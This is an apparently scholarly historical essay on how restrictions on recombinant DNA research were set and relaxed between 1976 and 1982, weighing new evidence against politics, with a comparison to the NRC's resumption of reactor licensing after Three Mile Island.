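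The Guidelines combined two containment scales, a physical one for the laboratory (P1 to P4) and a biological one for the organism (EK1 to EK3, after *E. coli* K-12). Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, stressed that every experiment needed a level on both, so that each barrier would limit the damage if the other failed.

| Level | Main requirements |
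|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice, on open benches |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments; safety cabinets for steps that produce a lot of airborne droplets |
| P3 | Controlled entry through air locks or double doors; inward airflow; safety cabinets for all work with open vessels |
| P4 | A separate building or sealed area; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of all waste and outgoing air |
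| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, which seldom settles in a healthy gut |
| EK2 | K-12 or vectors altered so that at most one in 100 million survives outside the laboratory, with laboratory tests to prove it |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

Suppose that in the summer of 1976 a biologist wants to find a certain monkey gene by breaking up all the DNA in the animal's cells and copying the pieces in *E. coli*. Her experiment is not on the Guidelines' list of forbidden experiments, because monkeys are not listed as dangerous pathogens and she expects no toxin or drug resistance. The Guidelines also allow the experiment only if she cannot get the same information by conventional methods.

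She then grades the danger. K-12 and her plasmid are harmless in themselves, so the grade depends on the monkey DNA. The grade rises because monkeys are close relatives of humans and because a random mixture of their DNA is more likely than a fly's to include a virus that can infect people. Time's *Doomsday* (1977) gives P4 as the level for work with primate cells. She also cannot use ordinary K-12, because any experiment above low risk required bacteria that the NIH had certified as EK2 or EK3. Her university's biohazard committee checks that she has the facilities, and the NIH makes its own assessment before funding the work.

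The rules now allowed her to start, but she would probably have had to wait. By January 1977 the NIH had certified only three EK2 systems, according to Singer, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system. Two new P4 laboratories were still not quite ready when Time reported on them later that year. She would have faced lower requirements if she had used fruit fly DNA, or a single monkey gene that had been purified and shown to be harmless. But the new method was by far the simplest way to purify a gene. The NIH had turned the circularity problem into a sequence of steps, in which she might first have to do the experiment under the strict requirements to qualify for the lower ones.

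Six classes of experiment stayed forbidden:

- using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, or from tumour viruses of moderate risk;
- deliberately copying genes for very potent toxins, such as those of botulism, diphtheria or snake venom;
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species;
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment;
- giving microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally, if this could make a medicine useless;
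- growing more than ten litres of an organism known to make a harmful product, unless the NIH committee made an exception.

The bans on toxin genes and drug resistance cover the most worrying part of type 1, and the ban on certain tumour viruses covers part of type 2. The Asilomar organisers had been willing to allow some drug resistance experiments under strict containment. Even if the moratorium ended in February 1975, the experiments people feared most were still banned in 1977, and most of the work that had resumed worried people less.

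In its draft environmental statement of August 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) acknowledged that there had been little experience with recombinant DNA experiments and that confidence in the Guidelines rested essentially on the judgement of scientists. They believed that harmful organisms were very unlikely to escape, and that any that did would do little or no harm. The containment levels supported the first belief. For the second, the NIH could point out that nobody was known to have created a hazardous organism by this method, but this was weak evidence because so few experiments had been done.

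It also argued on theoretical grounds that bacteria burdened with a useless foreign gene should grow more slowly than their rivals. If a new strain made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than the rest, it would fall to one in a million after about 200 generations, or some eight days at one generation an hour. The calculation depends on the assumed handicap. The NIH named an important exception, genes for antibiotic resistance, which can help their carriers survive and were the reason type 1 existed.

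New results on the hazard were few and mixed. Attempts to translate animal genes with bacterial protein-making machinery had not yielded faithful products, which was reassuring to those who feared that a gut bacterium might start making an animal hormone. But in 1976 researchers reported that they had put yeast DNA into *E. coli* that could not make histidine, an amino acid it needs, and that some of the bacteria could then grow without added histidine. This was the first suggestion that a gene from a more complex organism might work inside a bacterium, which several of the feared accidents required.

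### The Cambridge moratorium

On the day in 1976 that the NIH released its Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on whether Harvard University could build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted a guarantee of zero risk. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist whose own work was at stake, could say only that no known dangerous organism had ever come from such an experiment, and that the chance of one was extraordinarily low. A councillor, David Clem, asked what Ptashne would do if he did produce one. These exchanges, which Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) takes from recordings, show that the evidence available at the time was of little help to people without laboratory experience.

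Clem concluded that he was "not technically capable or able to evaluate the element of scientific risk" and looked instead at how the Guidelines had been developed. His reasoning fits the procedural explanation, but he objected to the process. He told Maxine Singer, who had come to defend the Guidelines, that people with a vested interest in an activity should not regulate it. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared the Guidelines to tobacco-safety rules written by the tobacco industry.

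Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA experiments in the city. The council instead appointed a review board of local residents, including a nun and an engineer. Distillations reports that the board had seven members, and Time reports eight. At the council's request, Harvard and MIT halted their P3 research while the board studied the matter, so the end of this second moratorium was tied from the start to a procedural step, the completion of the board's review.

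The board met twice a week for more than four months and spent over 100 hours on testimony and deliberation. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some additions, including checks on the health of laboratory workers and on whether the organisms survived or escaped. In February the council overrode Vellucci and passed an ordinance that allowed the work to resume. Time described the city's standards as only slightly stricter than the NIH's, but the ordinance also covered private laboratories in the city, while the NIH could bind only researchers it funded.

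Neither account mentions any new finding about the hazard between the hearing and the vote. The board's members learned a great deal, but most of it was already known to the scientists in June. Their decision could be called a kind of evidence, because people with no stake in the research heard both sides at length and came down in favour. It showed that the case for resuming could persuade a careful outsider, which has some value when the complaint is that the insiders were biased, but it added nothing to what was known about bacteria. The council had objected to the process in June, and it now had a process it could trust.

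### The four questions at the point of resumption

Berg's committee said the moratorium could end once the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to prevent recombinant DNA from spreading. The participants at Asilomar relied on the second condition. They could claim that existing equipment and good laboratory habits met it for the milder experiments. Most type 2 experiments in bacteria did not yet meet it, and under the participants' own rules those had to wait. In Cambridge the condition was a report from the review board, which the board delivered.

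By February 1975 there was good evidence that *E. coli* K-12 seldom passes its plasmids to other bacteria in the gut. But scientists were no more certain than in July 1974 whether the molecules they had deferred making would hurt anyone if they did spread. Two years later they also knew that a yeast gene could probably work in a bacterium, which was, if anything, a reason for more care.

In February 1975 the main change was that precautions designed for dangerous microbes now applied to molecular biologists, many of whom had worked at open tables and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth. The weakened bacteria were not yet available, and the NIH committee had not yet met. By February 1977 laboratories could obtain a few certified EK2 systems, universities had to have biohazard committees, and the NIH could cut off funding to anyone who broke the rules. The Asilomar organisers had conceded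 that their review scheme would work only if investigators showed "reasonable good will".

Nobody had answered the original question by either date. When the Cambridge council voted, the NIH was still fitting out a trailer in Bethesda, Maryland, where it planned to begin the worst-case experiments with animal tumour viruses that summer.

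## Whether new evidence or politics relaxed the recombinant DNA rules, 1977 to 1982

The NIH committee began revising the Guidelines in January 1977, less than seven months after the NIH issued them. The worst-case experiments with tumour viruses had not yet started, so their results cannot have prompted the revision. The results could still have affected how far the committee relaxed the rules, because the revision took almost two years.

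Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, gives two reasons why the rules needed changing so soon. Molecular biologists had written them without enough advice from experts on infections, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic strain. Researchers also resented needing NIH approval before changing anything in a project. Fredrickson, himself a regulator, therefore attributes the need for change to researchers' convenience as well as to better knowledge of the risks.

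| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August 1976 | Specialists in gut bacteria meet in Bethesda |
| January 1977 | The NIH committee starts work on a revision |
| February to April 1977 | Members of Congress introduce the first bills to regulate the research |
| May 1977 | Opponents file two lawsuits, one of them to stop the NIH's tumour-virus experiment |
| June 1977 | A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, assesses the risks of K-12 |
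| 14 July 1977 | Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the workshop, writes to Fredrickson about its conclusions |
| September 1977 | The NIH publishes a proposed revision |
| 27–29 January 1978 | A workshop at Ascot, England, considers viral DNA |
| March 1978 | A court refuses to stop the tumour-virus experiment |
| 28 July 1978 | The NIH publishes a second proposal |
| 22 December 1978 | The NIH issues the revised Guidelines, in force from 2 January 1979 |
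| 2 March 1979 | *Science* publishes the tumour-virus results |

The revision lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. It also gave outsiders more say, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The NIH committee had started with 14 members, all scientists. It now had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's committee had to include at least two people from outside the university to represent the surrounding community.

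New safety evidence does not explain these additions, because showing that a bacterium is harmless gives no reason to add more lawyers to a committee. Fredrickson complained that opponents wanted to exact "a more generous tax in procedure" if science was to proceed. He considered the extra procedure modest, and thought it worthwhile because nobody could now complain that the NIH had failed to consult the public.

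Procedure also accounts for much of the delay. Experts agreed about K-12 in June 1977, but the rules did not change for another eighteen months. In that time the NIH held a two-day hearing, mailed its second proposal to more than 2,500 people, allowed sixty days for comment, received 170 responses and attended another hearing before the general counsel of its parent department. Fredrickson wrote that opposition had come to focus more on due process for changing the Guidelines than on their subject. He partly blamed himself, because the original rules had no procedure for revising them.

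### Falmouth and Ascot

K-12 seemed unlikely to cause an epidemic because a bacterium needs a whole set of specialised genes to do so. It has to settle in the gut against competition from the bacteria already there, get past the body's defences, do damage and spread to other people. After decades in laboratories, K-12 seldom managed even the first step. Talbot points out that a recombinant DNA experiment usually adds at most one gene to the thousands a bacterium already has. One gene is very unlikely to supply everything K-12 lacks.

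This is mostly hazard evidence, because it concerns what K-12 would do to people after it had escaped. But not much of it was new. Fredrickson says the Falmouth workshop was meant to bring together "old and new information", and Novick's working group had reasoned similarly before Asilomar. The main change by 1977 was that the people who wrote the rules had consulted people who studied infections. Wright is therefore partly justified in putting "new evidence" in quotation marks. Still, a regulator who learned in 1977 what a specialist could have told him in 1975 had as good a reason to change a rule as if the evidence had just been discovered.

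The argument about K-12 did little to address the original fear about tumour viruses. Even if the bacterium was weak and never spread to anyone else, viral DNA might do harm by passing from a dying bacterium into gut cells. European and American experts discussed this at Ascot in January 1978, and a separate meeting dealt with plant diseases. According to Fredrickson, the meetings led to further changes in the proposed rules. The experts at Ascot could not have relied on the experiment designed to answer their question, because it was still the subject of a lawsuit.

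### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH directly tested the fear about tumour viruses. They chose polyoma because it infects mice so easily that even a small amount of working virus should be detectable. They joined the virus's DNA to vectors, copied it in *E. coli*, and gave mice the recombinant material by injection and by mouth.

Some of the recombinants contained one copy of the viral DNA and others contained two copies end to end. Polyoma DNA is a closed loop, which has to be cut open before it can be joined to a vector. A mouse cell would have to cut the viral DNA out at exactly the right places and join its ends to get a working virus from a single copy. With two copies, the cell can produce a complete loop much more easily by recombining the matching stretches.

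The single-copy recombinants did not infect the mice. The double-copy ones could, but their infectious dose was at least ten million times larger than that of the virus itself. No mouse became infected by mouth, the most likely route in a laboratory accident.

This was the best hazard evidence yet produced. By injecting the material, the researchers could see what would happen if every barrier failed. But they tested only one virus in one kind of animal, and they measured infection, not cancer. A piece of viral DNA can sometimes make a cell cancerous without being able to produce any virus.

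The results were published two months after the relaxed rules took effect. Neither Fredrickson nor Talbot says when regulators first saw them, but the lawsuit limits the possible dates. Time reported that the experiments were due to start in the summer of 1977, but opponents sued that May to block them, and the court did not refuse an injunction until March 1978. By then the committee had drafted its revision and the experts had met at Ascot. Rowe and Martin worked for the NIH, so officials could easily have heard early results later in 1978, while completing the final text. Such results might have made officials more confident about viral DNA, but they cannot explain why the NIH proposed to revise the rules.

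Critics were not reassured. In *Nature* in December 1979, Rosenberg and Simon argued that the results pointed towards a risk. The double-copy result gives some support to this reading, because it showed that DNA copied in a bacterium could still give an animal a tumour virus. The critics were right that the risk was not zero, but the recombinants were far less dangerous than the ordinary polyoma virus that laboratories already grew. A single experiment could not show whether the result for polyoma holds for other viruses.

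### The moratorium's authors change their minds

By early 1978, some of the scientists who had signed the 1974 letter were preparing to say publicly that they had been too worried. In *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)*, Paul Berg wrote that their earlier apprehensions now seemed "exaggerated and unwarranted". The draft is undated and unsigned, but a letter from another signatory, Nathans (1978), makes its date and author fairly clear. On 14 February, Nathans told Berg that he agreed with the proposed letter, but he asked what Berg meant by a radical alteration in views about genes and disease, and whether anyone had really isolated the gene for the hormone somatostatin. He also wanted to leave out a reference to public anxiety. All three passages appear in the draft on the pages Nathans gives.

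Nathans agreed with the draft, and Berg had used ideas from Stanley Cohen and David Hogness in an earlier version. But Norton Zinder, another signatory, had suggested waiting until "some of the smoke has cleared", as Berg (1977) put it in a letter to Nathans. The draft should therefore not be treated as a retraction by all eleven signatories.

Berg gave several reasons for the change of mind. Researchers had carried out more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA without any sign of harm to people or the environment. In the cases tested, the modified organisms competed poorly with their unmodified relatives unless conditions favoured them. Signs were growing that similar combinations of DNA arise in nature. Infectious disease experts agreed almost unanimously that K-12 could not settle in a normal gut or become a pathogen by gaining a little foreign DNA.

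The clean record of 250 investigations was fairly good evidence against a large risk, but not against a small one. If each investigation had a 1 per cent chance of causing noticeable harm, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be about 8 per cent (0.99^250). If the chance of harm were one in 10,000, the chance of seeing none would be 97.5 per cent, and regulators who feared an epidemic had good reason to care about a risk that small. Researchers had also done much of this work under containment, and cancers could take years to appear. The clean record therefore added little to what the experts on infections had said. The far longer record that Berg and Singer cited in 1995 was much stronger evidence, but it came too late for the 1978 revision.

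Berg also used the draft to argue against legislation. He wrote that a law would do little for safety, create an expensive bureaucracy and hold back research. In his earlier letter to Nathans, sent with four versions of the statement on 13 September 1977, he mentioned hearing that Senator Edward Kennedy was withdrawing his bill to regulate the research. He thought that if a committee of the National Academy of Sciences also came out against legislation, the matter might die and "our public statement would be unnecessary". Berg thus tied the statement closely to events in Congress, since a statement meant mainly to correct the scientific record would still have been necessary without a bill.

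Opposition to legislation also came before the Falmouth workshop. On 26 January, five months before the workshop, Hogness (1977) argued for relying on the NIH Guidelines instead of a federal law. So for Hogness at least, the findings on K-12 cannot have been the original reason for opposing a law, although they were useful in arguing against one.

None of this shows that Berg was insincere about the risk, since he could have had political reasons for publishing an opinion he held on scientific grounds. In January, Berg (1979) told a senator that his early concerns had "long been dissipated". In July, Berg (1979) told a West German committee that they had largely been dispelled, though he added that some vigilance might be prudent. Both letters were also about proposed laws, but he and Singer took the same view in 1995, when they had no bill to defeat and could have admitted exaggerating.

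### How the findings spread

Wright is interested in how people used the findings, and in *Molecular Politics* her discussion of the scientific meetings leads to a part headed "Dissemination/Legitimation". The order of events gives her some support. On 24 July 1977, ten days after Gorbach's letter, the *New York Times* ran an unsigned piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All", which Wright lists in her references. The workshop papers did not appear in a journal until May 1978, so for ten months members of Congress mostly had to rely on summaries while they were deciding whether to pass a law.

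People also worded the finding more strongly as they repeated it. Fredrickson described it as the improbability of converting K-12 into an *epidemic* pathogen. In September 1977, Berg wrote in *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)* (Berg, 1977) that there was "little or no likelihood" that the strain could become infectious or pathogenic at all. In the version that Nathans read in February 1978, this qualification was gone and the claim was that K-12 could not become a pathogen. Talbot repeated this stronger claim in 1983 as the consensus reached at Falmouth.

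Leaving out the word "epidemic" makes a practical difference, because a bacterium that makes one laboratory worker ill and then dies out is a pathogen even though it causes no epidemic. The argument about specialised genes is very strong against an epidemic, which would require the bacterium to spread from person to person, but weaker against harm to a single worker who is taking antibiotics and swallows a large dose.

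Berg also dropped a caveat. In September he had admitted that more experiments were needed on how well a wider variety of recombinant organisms survive, and on how often species exchange genes in nature. The February draft omits this and mentions no new tests on other organisms that would justify the omission. Journalists sometimes went further than the scientists' drafts. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that new findings had convinced some of those who first raised the alarm that the work could be done "in absolute safety". He added that these scientists were now working intensively to head off the strictest provisions, especially those in Kennedy's bill.

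Other people had more obviously financial reasons to follow the bills. On 1 August 1977, the University of Minnesota's patent administrator thanked a government patent lawyer for news about recombinant DNA and said it was hard to tell from a distance which bill the university should spend its efforts on (Fornell, 1977, *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*). Fredrickson was hardly a neutral judge of legislation. In a letter to a sympathetic correspondent, he admitted that he had been too optimistic about containing the damage to science from "the hurricane of political action that now envelopes us".

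Interests therefore explain a good deal about how people presented the evidence and why Congress did not legislate, but they explain the 1978 revision less well. Three days after it took effect, Berg complained to the senator about interminable committee meetings and months of "paper pushing", and called the outcome a victory for "the politicians of science rather than scientists". His complaint suggests that scientists had not simply got what they wanted. Califano, the secretary of the NIH's parent department, had taken over appointing the NIH committee's members, and environmental groups had won more public participation. Wright counts governments and the public among the interests she considers, so her explanation can accommodate such a compromise, but an explanation that allows for any winner does not predict much about the rules themselves.

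The content of the revision better supports the view that the NIH was learning from new evidence. The NIH was relaxing the rules most where the case for safety was strongest, even though this hindered researchers who wanted to use other organisms. If scientists' influence had been the main cause, we would expect the rules to loosen for every organism they wanted to use. But the rules proposed in 1978 remained very strict for some bacteria about which experts had offered no reassurance comparable to that for *E. coli*. A host other than *E. coli* could qualify as safe only if it was unlikely to survive in its natural environment. *Streptomyces lividans*, a soil bacterium, survives well in soil and could not qualify. One scientist complained that the rules would in effect forbid a harmless experiment with it, even under high containment.

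### The relaxations after 1978

The revised Guidelines allowed anyone to propose a change. The NIH had to publish the proposal for comment at least thirty days before its committee discussed it in public and voted. Talbot lists thirteen sets of changes published under this procedure between April 1979 and August 1982, about one every three months. By the end of that period, the NIH had exempted many more experiments, lowered containment requirements for most of the others and reduced the number that needed advance approval.

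Talbot says that experiments on the risks provided part of the scientific support for these changes, but the NIH was slow to organise them. Berg's committee had asked for a programme of experiments in 1974. The NIH published a proposed plan in April 1979, three months after it had relaxed the rules, and settled it that September, the same month its committee voted for a broad exemption for work with *E. coli*. Rowe was one of the two scientists behind the exemption proposal, which Wright calls the first move towards dismantling the NIH controls. He probably knew the polyoma evidence as well as anyone, but he was also asking the committee to act on the results of his own experiment.

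The vote shows how regulators responded to unwelcome results, because they had several by then. A dissenting member of the committee, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, urged Fredrickson to reconsider the exemption. He pointed out that Stuart Levy had found that disabled strains survived in people at higher levels than predicted. Roy Curtiss, who had developed the strains, had already told Fredrickson about this. Other NIH-funded studies found that *E. coli* survived better than expected in sewage plants, in the air and on laboratory benches. Nobody had adequately tested whether the disabled strains could pass genes to anaerobic bacteria, which live without oxygen and make up most of the bacteria in the human gut.

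Not all the tests of disabled strains were worrying. Researchers tried several times to establish one strain, χ1776, in germ-free rats and mice, which have no gut bacteria to compete with it. They recovered no living χ1776 for up to two months afterwards. These results are hard to reconcile with Levy's, and a cautious committee might have waited until someone had explained the difference.

The exemption can still be defended, because the dissenter's evidence was mainly about how long the bacteria survive and whether they pass on their genes. Better survival makes little difference if K-12 is harmless even when it carries foreign DNA. But the experts had judged whether K-12 itself would become dangerous, and had not tested every gene that someone might put into it. Survival and transfer still mattered for a gene that could do harm in another bacterium. The EK2 grade had also depended on a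 specific limit on survival outside the laboratory. When tests cast doubt on disabled strains, a committee guided only by evidence would at least have reconsidered that limit before exempting so much work.

The dissenter also described a proposal concerning foot-and-mouth disease, a highly infectious disease of livestock. Scientists at a federal laboratory on Plum Island, New York, wanted to copy pieces of the virus's genetic material and send them to Genentech, a biotechnology company, for vaccine research in a P2 laboratory near San Francisco. Committee members heard that the last American outbreak had been in 1929. After they voted, a lay member told them about an outbreak the year before, close to the Plum Island laboratory. The experts who came to support the proposal had not mentioned it. The plan may have been safe anyway, since it involved only pieces of the virus. But the committee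 voted on incomplete information from people who wanted the proposal approved, as the interests explanation would lead one to expect.

Several companies also put pressure on the ten-litre limit by asking for permission to grow larger volumes of bacteria that made insulin, growth hormone, somatostatin or interferon, although the Guidelines did not bind them. The committee studied the proposals and recommended approval, which the NIH gave. The NIH paired this permission with recommendations for physical containment in large-scale work, published in April 1980.

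### Which fears the evidence covered

The evidence was strongest against the fear that K-12 would become an epidemic strain. Experts had a good explanation of why this was improbable, and the dissenter's results did not contradict that explanation. This justified a large reduction in containment, since most laboratories used K-12 and some of the strictest rules existed to keep it from escaping.

It was less clear whether K-12 would pass a harmful gene to a hardier gut bacterium. Anderson and Smith had shown before the moratorium ended that transfer was rare, but in 1979 the anaerobic bacteria were still untested. Even if a transfer occurred, it would do lasting harm only if the new bacterium kept the gene, which was most likely for antibiotic-resistance genes.

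The evidence on whether bacteria could make animal proteins was mixed. In 1977 researchers discovered that animal genes are interrupted by stretches of DNA that cells have to edit out of the message. Bacteria generally cannot do this, so a randomly chosen piece of animal DNA was less likely to make a working protein in the gut than people had feared. That same year, however, scientists chemically synthesized a gene for somatostatin and got *E. coli* to produce the hormone. This removed one of the reassuring arguments of 1976, at least for experiments designed to make a protein. In his 1978 draft, Berg mentioned work on the somatostatin gene only as progress towards useful medicines. If evidence alone had guided the debate, people would have treated the result as relevant to risk as well, even if they decided that K-12 was too feeble for it to matter.

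The polyoma result made the feared accident with tumour viruses look much less likely, but extending that result to other viruses required arguing that their DNA would behave similarly.

The findings about K-12 could not be extended to other hosts, such as soil bacteria or yeasts, because hosts differ in their ability to survive, the organisms they exchange genes with and their relation to disease. Fredrickson acknowledged that the original rules had not given enough thought to organisms that exchange DNA in nature. There was a reasonable argument for relaxing the rules on some of these exchanges, because an experiment that only repeats what the organisms already do is unlikely to create a new danger. But this had to be shown separately for each group of organisms.

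The evidence was least useful for judging the safety of deliberate release into the environment. By 1983, according to Talbot, people were exploring ways to use modified microbes to extract metals from ore and turn sewage into fuel, and hoped eventually to give crops genes for capturing nitrogen from the air. K-12 was reassuring because it did badly outside the laboratory, but an organism meant for use in a field would have to do well there. Its safety would depend on its effects on the plants, animals and other microbes around it, which none of the feeding tests or mouse experiments had examined.

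## What had been fixed when US reactor licensing resumed after Three Mile Island

When the NRC let new plants start up again in 1980, it knew a good deal about what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island, whereas biologists had resumed work on recombinant DNA without knowing whether the accident they feared could happen. The question for reactor licensing is how much of what went wrong had been fixed.

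### The accident and the halt

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of TMI-2, Three Mile Island's second reactor. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their pipes for eight minutes. The reactor had shut itself down as designed, but its fuel still gave off heat. The rising pressure opened a relief valve, which then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

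The operators also had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. They judged it from the level in a neighbouring tank, the pressuriser. That level rose even as the system lost water, because steam was forming in the hot coolant and pushing water into the tank. Their training had warned them against overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and much of the core boiled dry. The zirconium around the fuel reacted with steam to make hydrogen, some of which burned inside the containment building that afternoon.

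Local officials had evacuation plans only for the area within five miles of the plant and had to improvise anything larger. On 30 March the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. More than 100,000 people left the area.

The NRC's commissioners could stop licensing without a new law by no longer granting the operating licences that finished reactors need to run. They set no date for starting again. In November 1979 they also suspended a rule that had let a licence take effect once a hearing board approved it, so every new licence then needed their own vote. The commissioners chose this halt, whereas the NRC's halt of 2012 to 2014 followed a court ruling on spent fuel. In the NRC's *Supplement No. 1 to the Safety Evaluation Report* for the Sequoyah plant, the staff wrote that the Commission had "paused" (their quotation marks) to assess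 the accident's impact.

The pause covered only new licences. Most reactors that already had one kept running, and the NRC sent their owners instructions. According to *Task II.K* in the NRC's record of generic safety issues, the agency issued nine bulletins between 1 April and 26 July 1979 to various plants, depending on reactor design, and a task force then reviewed the owners' replies.

Pausing new licenses while old reactors kept running is odd if the purpose was to protect people from reactors that were too dangerous to run. The old reactors were the more urgent safety case because their cores were already full of radioactive material. There were practical reasons to pause only new licenses, since shutting the old plants would have cut the electricity supply and engineers can change a plant more easily before it becomes radioactive. But on that reasoning, the pause was mainly a way to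 avoid licensing more plants under rules the NRC expected to rewrite, and one would expect it to end when the new rules were ready.

### Licensing before the plan was finished

Licensing resumed slightly before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had fully approved the prerequisites for resuming it. A commission appointed by the President, an NRC special inquiry and several staff task forces had investigated the accident, and the NRC's staff combined their recommendations in "TMI Action Plan Prerequisites for Resumption of Licensing". The NRC reviewed the plan on 7 February 1980 and did not fully approve the prerequisites, but indicated that it would meanwhile consider a proposal from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to run special tests at Sequoyah Unit 1 at no more than 5 per cent of full power.

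Three weeks later, on 29 February, the NRC gave TVA a licence to load fuel and test at low power (*Sequoyah Nuclear Plant, Unit 1*, 1980). The staff had judged the plant against draft revisions of the Action Plan, so the NRC resumed licensing before adopting the criterion it had written for ending the pause.

The 5 per cent limit makes the decision easier to defend. A new core run at low power has built up little radioactive material and produces little heat after shutdown, so operators have more time to correct a mistake and an accident would release less. TVA also proposed to run tests during this period. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel that advises the NRC, recorded that these would improve operators' training and provide new experimental information on how a plant behaves during a disturbance. The committee noted in the same report that various implications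 of the accident for Sequoyah "remain to be decided".

Low-power testing is a better solution to the circularity problem than the biologists at Asilomar found, because it let the NRC and TVA learn from the activity in its least dangerous form, at one plant. At first the NRC was even more cautious, allowing TVA only to load fuel and run tests at zero power until a licence amendment of 10 July permitted the low-power test programme.

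On 15 May the Commission approved a list of requirements for new operating licences, which the NRC published as NUREG-0694. The Action Plan, NUREG-0660, also came out in May, and a policy statement of 16 June set out how to apply the list. By then, the NRC had already used an earlier version of the list to license three plants for fuel loading and low-power testing. The NRC soon revised the plan, according to its *Section 1 TMI Action Plan Items*. The last chapter had called for 17 actions by the commissioners themselves, on policy, organisation and management, and in July the NRC regrouped them under seven subjects.

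The first full-power licence went to another plant, North Anna Unit 2 in Virginia, in August. Sequoyah followed on 17 September. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the operation of Sequoyah Nuclear Plant* (1980), a second supplement issued that August, referred to "a short-term licensing pause" during which the agency had established additional requirements. By the end of the pause, the NRC had a list of requirements that it had lacked at the start.

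### What was on the list

NUREG-0694 sorted the requirements by deadline. Owners had to meet some before loading fuel and testing at low power, and others before going to full power. The NRC also assigned itself a set of tasks. The remaining requirements had later deadlines, and a plant could run at full power while its owner worked on them.

The low-power requirements dealt largely with operators and the information they could see. They included a direct indicator in the control room of whether a relief valve was open, which the operators at TMI-2 had lacked. The full-power requirements, as the NRC's staff applied them to Sequoyah, also dealt more with people than with equipment. They covered TVA's management, shift staffing, emergency procedures, and training for operators in how to limit the damage once a core had begun to fail. The equipment requirements included emergency power for the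 heaters that control the reactor's pressure and more dependable closing of the pipes that pass through the containment wall.

The NRC's own tasks included writing rules on accidents that badly damage the core and dividing responsibility for emergency plans with the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Such work can matter a great deal later, but it changes nothing at a plant on the day the plant starts.

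Most of the requirements with later dates were for hardware. The full-power licence the NRC sent to TVA in *Sequoyah Nuclear Plant, Unit 1* (Eisenhut, 1980) has ten of these dated conditions. Eight concern equipment or facilities, one concerns training and one concerns valve tests. Seven more conditions from the Action Plan were tied to full-power operation, and some of these were also due after it began. Comparing the conditions with the failures at TMI-2 shows how much was still outstanding.

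| Trouble at TMI-2 | What TVA still had to do at Sequoyah | Due |
|---|---|---|
| A relief valve stuck open | Test relief and safety valves under the conditions expected in an accident | Before 1 July 1981 |
| Operators did not know the core was short of water | Install instruments that clearly indicate inadequate cooling | 1 January 1982 |
| The control room was confusing | Complete a detailed review of its design | Before restarting after the first refuelling |
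| Backup feedwater did not reach the steam generators | Upgrade the system's automatic start to safety-grade quality where necessary | 1 January 1981 |
| Operators misread the accident | Revise emergency procedures and brief the operators | Within the equivalent of 30 days at full power |
| Nobody on shift could analyse what was happening | Finish training the engineers who advise each shift | 1 January 1981 |
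| Gas collected in the reactor | Fit vents that operators can open from the control room | 1 January 1982 |
| Hydrogen burned in the containment building | Show that an interim control system would work, then install an adequate one | 31 January 1981 and 31 January 1982 |

The table makes Sequoyah look worse than it was, because TVA had already acted on most of these problems. In September 1980 engineers were advising the shifts, although they had not finished their training, which was to be equivalent to about 60 semester hours of college. Operators could also see whether a relief valve had stuck. But no test had yet confirmed that Sequoyah's valves would close properly in an accident.

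By September 1980, most of the improvement since March 1979 was in the control room staff and their instructions. Starting there made practical sense, because an owner can hire and train people in months, while reactor safety equipment takes longer to design, order and test. But training is also the hardest protection to check. It is much harder for an inspector to establish whether a tired operator will understand an unfamiliar accident than to see whether a vent has been installed.

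The NRC had granted licences with work outstanding even before the accident. In its original evaluation of Sequoyah, issued in March 1979, the staff separated the issues TVA had to settle before getting a licence from those it could settle afterwards as licence conditions. The NRC added the new requirements to this arrangement. Licence conditions are legally binding, so they were a firmer commitment than the Asilomar organisers' hopes for weakened bacteria. But TVA could run the reactor while it worked on the vents, whereas the biologists had to wait for their safer vectors.

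The accident showed how dangerous small leaks and operator error could be, and the NRC responded with these stricter requirements, as the learning explanation predicts. But learning cannot explain why the pause ended when it did, because nothing found in the meantime suggested that a serious accident was less likely than people had thought in the spring of 1979. The most reassuring evidence was that TMI-2's containment building had held, but everyone knew that within days, and Sequoyah's building was of a weaker kind.

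### Hydrogen at Sequoyah

Sequoyah has an ice condenser, a set of ice baskets inside the containment building that condenses the steam from a burst pipe. Because the ice keeps the pressure down, the designers could make the building smaller and weaker. But the ice does not stop hydrogen from burning. The NRC knew about this problem before it issued even the low-power licence. Its staff listed the effect of large amounts of hydrogen in ice-condenser plants among their topics at a Commission meeting on Sequoyah in early 1980.

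Six months later, in August, they concluded that Sequoyah could run safely at full power "except for the issue of hydrogen control". TVA proposed to burn the hydrogen on purpose. Glow plugs of the kind used in diesel engines would light the gas as it escaped, in many small burns, before enough could build up for a large one. According to NRC slides on the interim system, TVA planned 30 glow plugs, 18 of them in the lower compartment of the building, and expected to finish installing and testing them by 15 September. It needed the Commission's approval before making them operable.

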